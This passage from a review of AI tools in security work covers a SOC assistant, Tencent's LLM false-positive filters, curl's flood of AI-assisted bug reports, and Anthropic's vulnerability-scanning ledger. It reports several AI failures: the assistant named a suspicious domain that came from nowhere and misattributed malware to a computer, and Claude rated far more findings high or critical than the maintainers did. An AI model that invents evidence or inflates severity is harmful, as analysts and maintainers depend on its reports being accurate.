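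The people who maintained the classifier were more interested in the explanations. They looked for wrong predictions in order to retrain it, so they needed to know what it had relied on. The researchers interviewed three of them, and all three wanted the display to include a confidence score.

### An assistant that fetches the evidence

For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for 14 months and built an assistant, called the Companion, around the job they had learned. It reads an alert, searches the network logs, looks up suspicious addresses, finds out whose computer is involved, and drafts the report that an analyst would otherwise write, but it cannot change anything on the network.

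Experienced analysts could use the Companion on real alerts during the last four months, but at first hardly any did. It reported the results of its lookups in text, and analysts would not rely on them even when they were correct. One repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then had a separate program visit each page the Companion consulted and attach a screenshot, which the language model could not have made up as it could a sentence about a web address.

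Analysts used the Companion for 1.4% of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9% in the last four. The screenshots are a plausible cause, since they let an analyst confirm a result at a glance, and analysts already attached screenshots to their own reports. But the analysts also became more familiar with the tool, wrote their own instructions for it and received an improved report layout. Only three tickets date from before the screenshots, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

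Analysts reused the Companion's text in 91% of the 108 tickets that the researchers studied, but kept its verdict in only 67%. The paper's counts show where they disagreed:

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst agreed | Analyst was less alarmed | Analyst was more alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 26 | 2 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 8 | 0 |

Banstola and colleagues take the analysts' corrections as a sign that they did not trust the Companion too much. However, 34 of the 36 changes made an alert less serious, and analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, because most alerts in a SOC are harmless. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, though, so an attack that both the Companion and the analyst missed would not appear in the data. Even if someone had confirmed all 38 verdicts, the true error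 rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%.

Many disagreements arose because analysts knew something about the university that the tool had no way to look up, as with the redirect. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign concerned Cloudflare tunnels, which make a program on somebody's own computer reachable from the internet. In a company this could be a sign of intrusion, but students do it all the time. Unlike in the redirect case, the missing fact was a base rate, which makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an attacker could use a tunnel too.

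A screenshot can show that a lookup took place, but not whether it was relevant. One alert included a link to known malware as background. The Companion looked up the malware and reported it as if it were on the computer in question, although nothing connected the two. A screenshot of that lookup would have been genuine. On another ticket, the Companion named a suspicious domain that was not in the alert or any lookup, which the analyst discovered by asking where the domain had come from.

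The three most frequent users thought the Companion saved them time, and the researchers estimate the saving at 30% to 50%. That estimate is based on the analysts' own guesses about how long tickets took by hand. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion, and may have picked the ones it handled well.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) spent six months with the security team of a multinational company for *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. One of their tools wrote search queries for the team's log system. It began with examples taken mainly from the vendor's website, and analysts complained that its queries were poor. It could not read the details of an alert, so it filled in generic or invented values. The researchers added examples from the analysts' own work and a box for log data, and the analysts then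 reported using the tool more.

This again suggests that local information matters more than a better explanation of the model's reasoning. But the SOC's director had told analysts to contribute examples, which may also have encouraged them to use the tool. Hahn and colleagues also did not measure whether investigations became more accurate.

### What false alarms cost at Tencent

Few organisations publish how many of their alerts are false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the advertising division of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. Its static analyser scans every code change. Developers examine each alarm, and a second person reviews those the developer calls false.

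Reviewers had found that 328 (76%) of 433 alarms about three common kinds of bug were false. Du and colleagues put the rate above 90% if they include records they had discarded, for example because the code was incomplete. Each round of review takes about ten minutes and a false alarm takes two rounds, so the 328 would have taken about 109 hours. The ten-minute figure is less reliable than the alarm counts because it comes from interviews with five employees.

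The researchers then tested whether language models could remove the false alarms. The best method, which combines a model with program analysis, removed 94% to 98% of them, depending on the model, for at most 12 cents per alarm. It also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. The version with Claude Opus 4, which kept the most real bugs, would have discarded about 308 false alarms and 13 real bugs.

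Removing those alarms would save about 105 hours of review, or roughly eight hours for each bug missed. The filter would therefore be worth using only if the average missed bug did less harm than losing a day's work. That may be true of a division by zero in an internal report, but it is almost certainly not true of a flaw that lets an attacker in. Tencent could instead use the filter to replace only the second reviewer. A developer would still see every alarm, but the filter would save about half as much time.

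Du and colleagues tested the filters on old alarms with known answers, which is a good way to count a filter's mistakes. They also argue that the models' written explanations greatly help human reviewers, but no reviewers used these explanations in the study.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

Open-source maintainers receive reports from strangers about their code. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a program and library that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations. He has described on his blog how these reports have changed.

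During 2025, curl received a flood of reports that people had produced with chatbots and not checked. In *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Stenberg described reports with invented function names and false alarms about any use of `strcpy`. The reports were long and elaborate, and maintainers had to disprove each one. The project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026.

At the same time, people who knew how to use AI were already finding real problems in curl with it. In September 2025, one security researcher sent the project more than 200 suspected problems, found mostly with a tool called ZeroPath, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes as a result. Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg covered both experiences in a conference keynote in February 2026.

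By the autumn of 2026, curl had almost stopped receiving worthless reports. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that every vulnerability report of the past few months had involved AI and that the reports were typically accurate. Better models are probably much of the reason, but curl had also stopped paying for reports and changed how it received them, which would have discouraged careless reporters anyway.

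The accurate reports caused a new problem by overloading the maintainers. In May 2026, Stenberg received more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and spent nearly all his time on them. For each report, he had to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a fix, find when the flaw entered the code, and publish an advisory. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to recover.

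Some of the reports were important. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the project would release a new version early, in October, because of one flaw, only the third since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. A maintainer who had learned from experience in 2025 to ignore AI-assisted reports could have left the flaw unfixed.

### Forty-five reports in one email

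Anthropic offers a free service, OSS Scanner, that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities if their maintainers ask for it. On 5 November 2026, it sent curl 45 reports with reproducers. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner's precision was 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real problem counts, so a practitioner needs to know which figure a company is quoting. The 11% also depends on how curl defines a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its standard, and now treats a flaw as an ordinary bug if it is too unlikely to hurt anybody.

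The reproducers did not settle this question, because real programs might never use curl the same way. Stenberg had already complained about AI-generated reports that combine options in ways nobody uses. Deciding whether a flaw matters requires knowing how people use the software, much as judging the redirect alert required knowing who controlled the database.

The one completely wrong report described curl's correct code as unsafe and proposed a patch. Applying the patch without checking the report would have introduced the same vulnerability it was meant to fix.

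An earlier scan with Claude Mythos Preview had a similar outcome. Its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after several hours of work the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. These results come from one unusually well-tested project, so they can't show how often such findings are valid in other projects.

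### What the public ledger counts

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its strongest models, and publishes a ledger of those it finds in open-source code. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger in November:

| Entry in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings in total | 37,966 |
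| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Poireault (2026) brought the criticism to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. According to the headline figures, only 0.6% of the 37,966 findings led to a repair. Most of these findings are candidates that no person has examined, so the low percentage is little evidence of how many are real.

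The number of repairs may also be too low. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws while its ledger listed 202. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, also counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism partly justified and partly a misreading. The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software with the same model.

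VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, given the many duplicates and withdrawals. The duplicates are weak grounds for doubt, because two people can report the same real flaw, but the withdrawals are a better reason to ask how Anthropic calculates the figure.

The severity ratings are a clearer problem. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A team that sorted its work by Claude's ratings would give nearly every finding high priority. VulnCheck sells information for ranking vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in this gap, but anyone can compare the ratings in the ledger.

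### Whether finding or checking sets the pace

In the open-source part of Glasswing, checking candidates is slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that people had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates in six months, and named human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. That is about 230 reviews a week. Between early September and early November, the ledger's total grew by about 1,500 findings a week, more than six times as fast. At 230 reviews a week, the candidates still waiting in October would take almost two years to examine, even if no new ones arrived.

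The same imbalance exists on a smaller scale at Tencent, where people took 10 to 20 minutes to assess an alarm and language models took two seconds to two minutes. A faster detector would not help either organisation much unless its alerts were also quicker to check.

AI has not sped up every part of checking equally. Stenberg says writing a reproducer used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes "a prompt or two". Maintainers still have to use their judgement to decide whether a flaw could hurt anybody and to repair it well. Many of the 45 reports came with a patch, but the maintainers usually had to work out the repair themselves. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still unrepaired when Stenberg wrote about them.

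VulnCheck points out that OSS Scanner also moves some of the checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Maintainers know their own software best, so they may well check a finding faster than an outsider. But there are few of them, and they did not choose how many reports would arrive at once. In October 2026, curl began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that volunteers could help assess them, accepting that attackers would learn of those flaws sooner.

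Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider its place in the programme if the findings remain so trivial. Leaving would spare the maintainers from sorting out dozens of minor bugs, but they would have to find the real vulnerabilities, such as the five in the first batch, some other way.
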